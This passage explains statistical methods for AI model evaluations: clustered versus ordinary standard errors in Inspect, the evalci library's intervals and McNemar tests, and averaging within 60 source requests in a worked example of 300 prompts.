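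The NIST paper by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on similar questions. An evaluator can apply this by stating which of the two each interval describes. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free program for running evaluations, has a built-in stderr() function that, according to Miller, calculates the ordinary standard error correctly, including for fractional scores. For method A, however, the ordinary standard error is 1.7 points, half the clustered value.

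The evalci library by Chandrahas reads a table with one row per item, calculates Wilson and exact intervals, compares models in pairs and applies Holm's correction. Its McNemar test uses the exact form for fewer than 25 discordant prompts and the continuity-corrected form otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both of these conservative versions. The library bootstraps the interval for a difference, so the interval has zero width if two models agree on every prompt.

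The library can resample whole clusters to compute a confidence interval, but its paired tests treat each row as independent. On the 300 prompts of the running example, its McNemar's test would give p = 0.023. To account for the clustering, the evaluator can first average each method's scores within each source request and enter the 60 averages as items. The library's permutation test then randomly flips the sign of each request's difference between methods and gives p = 0.13.
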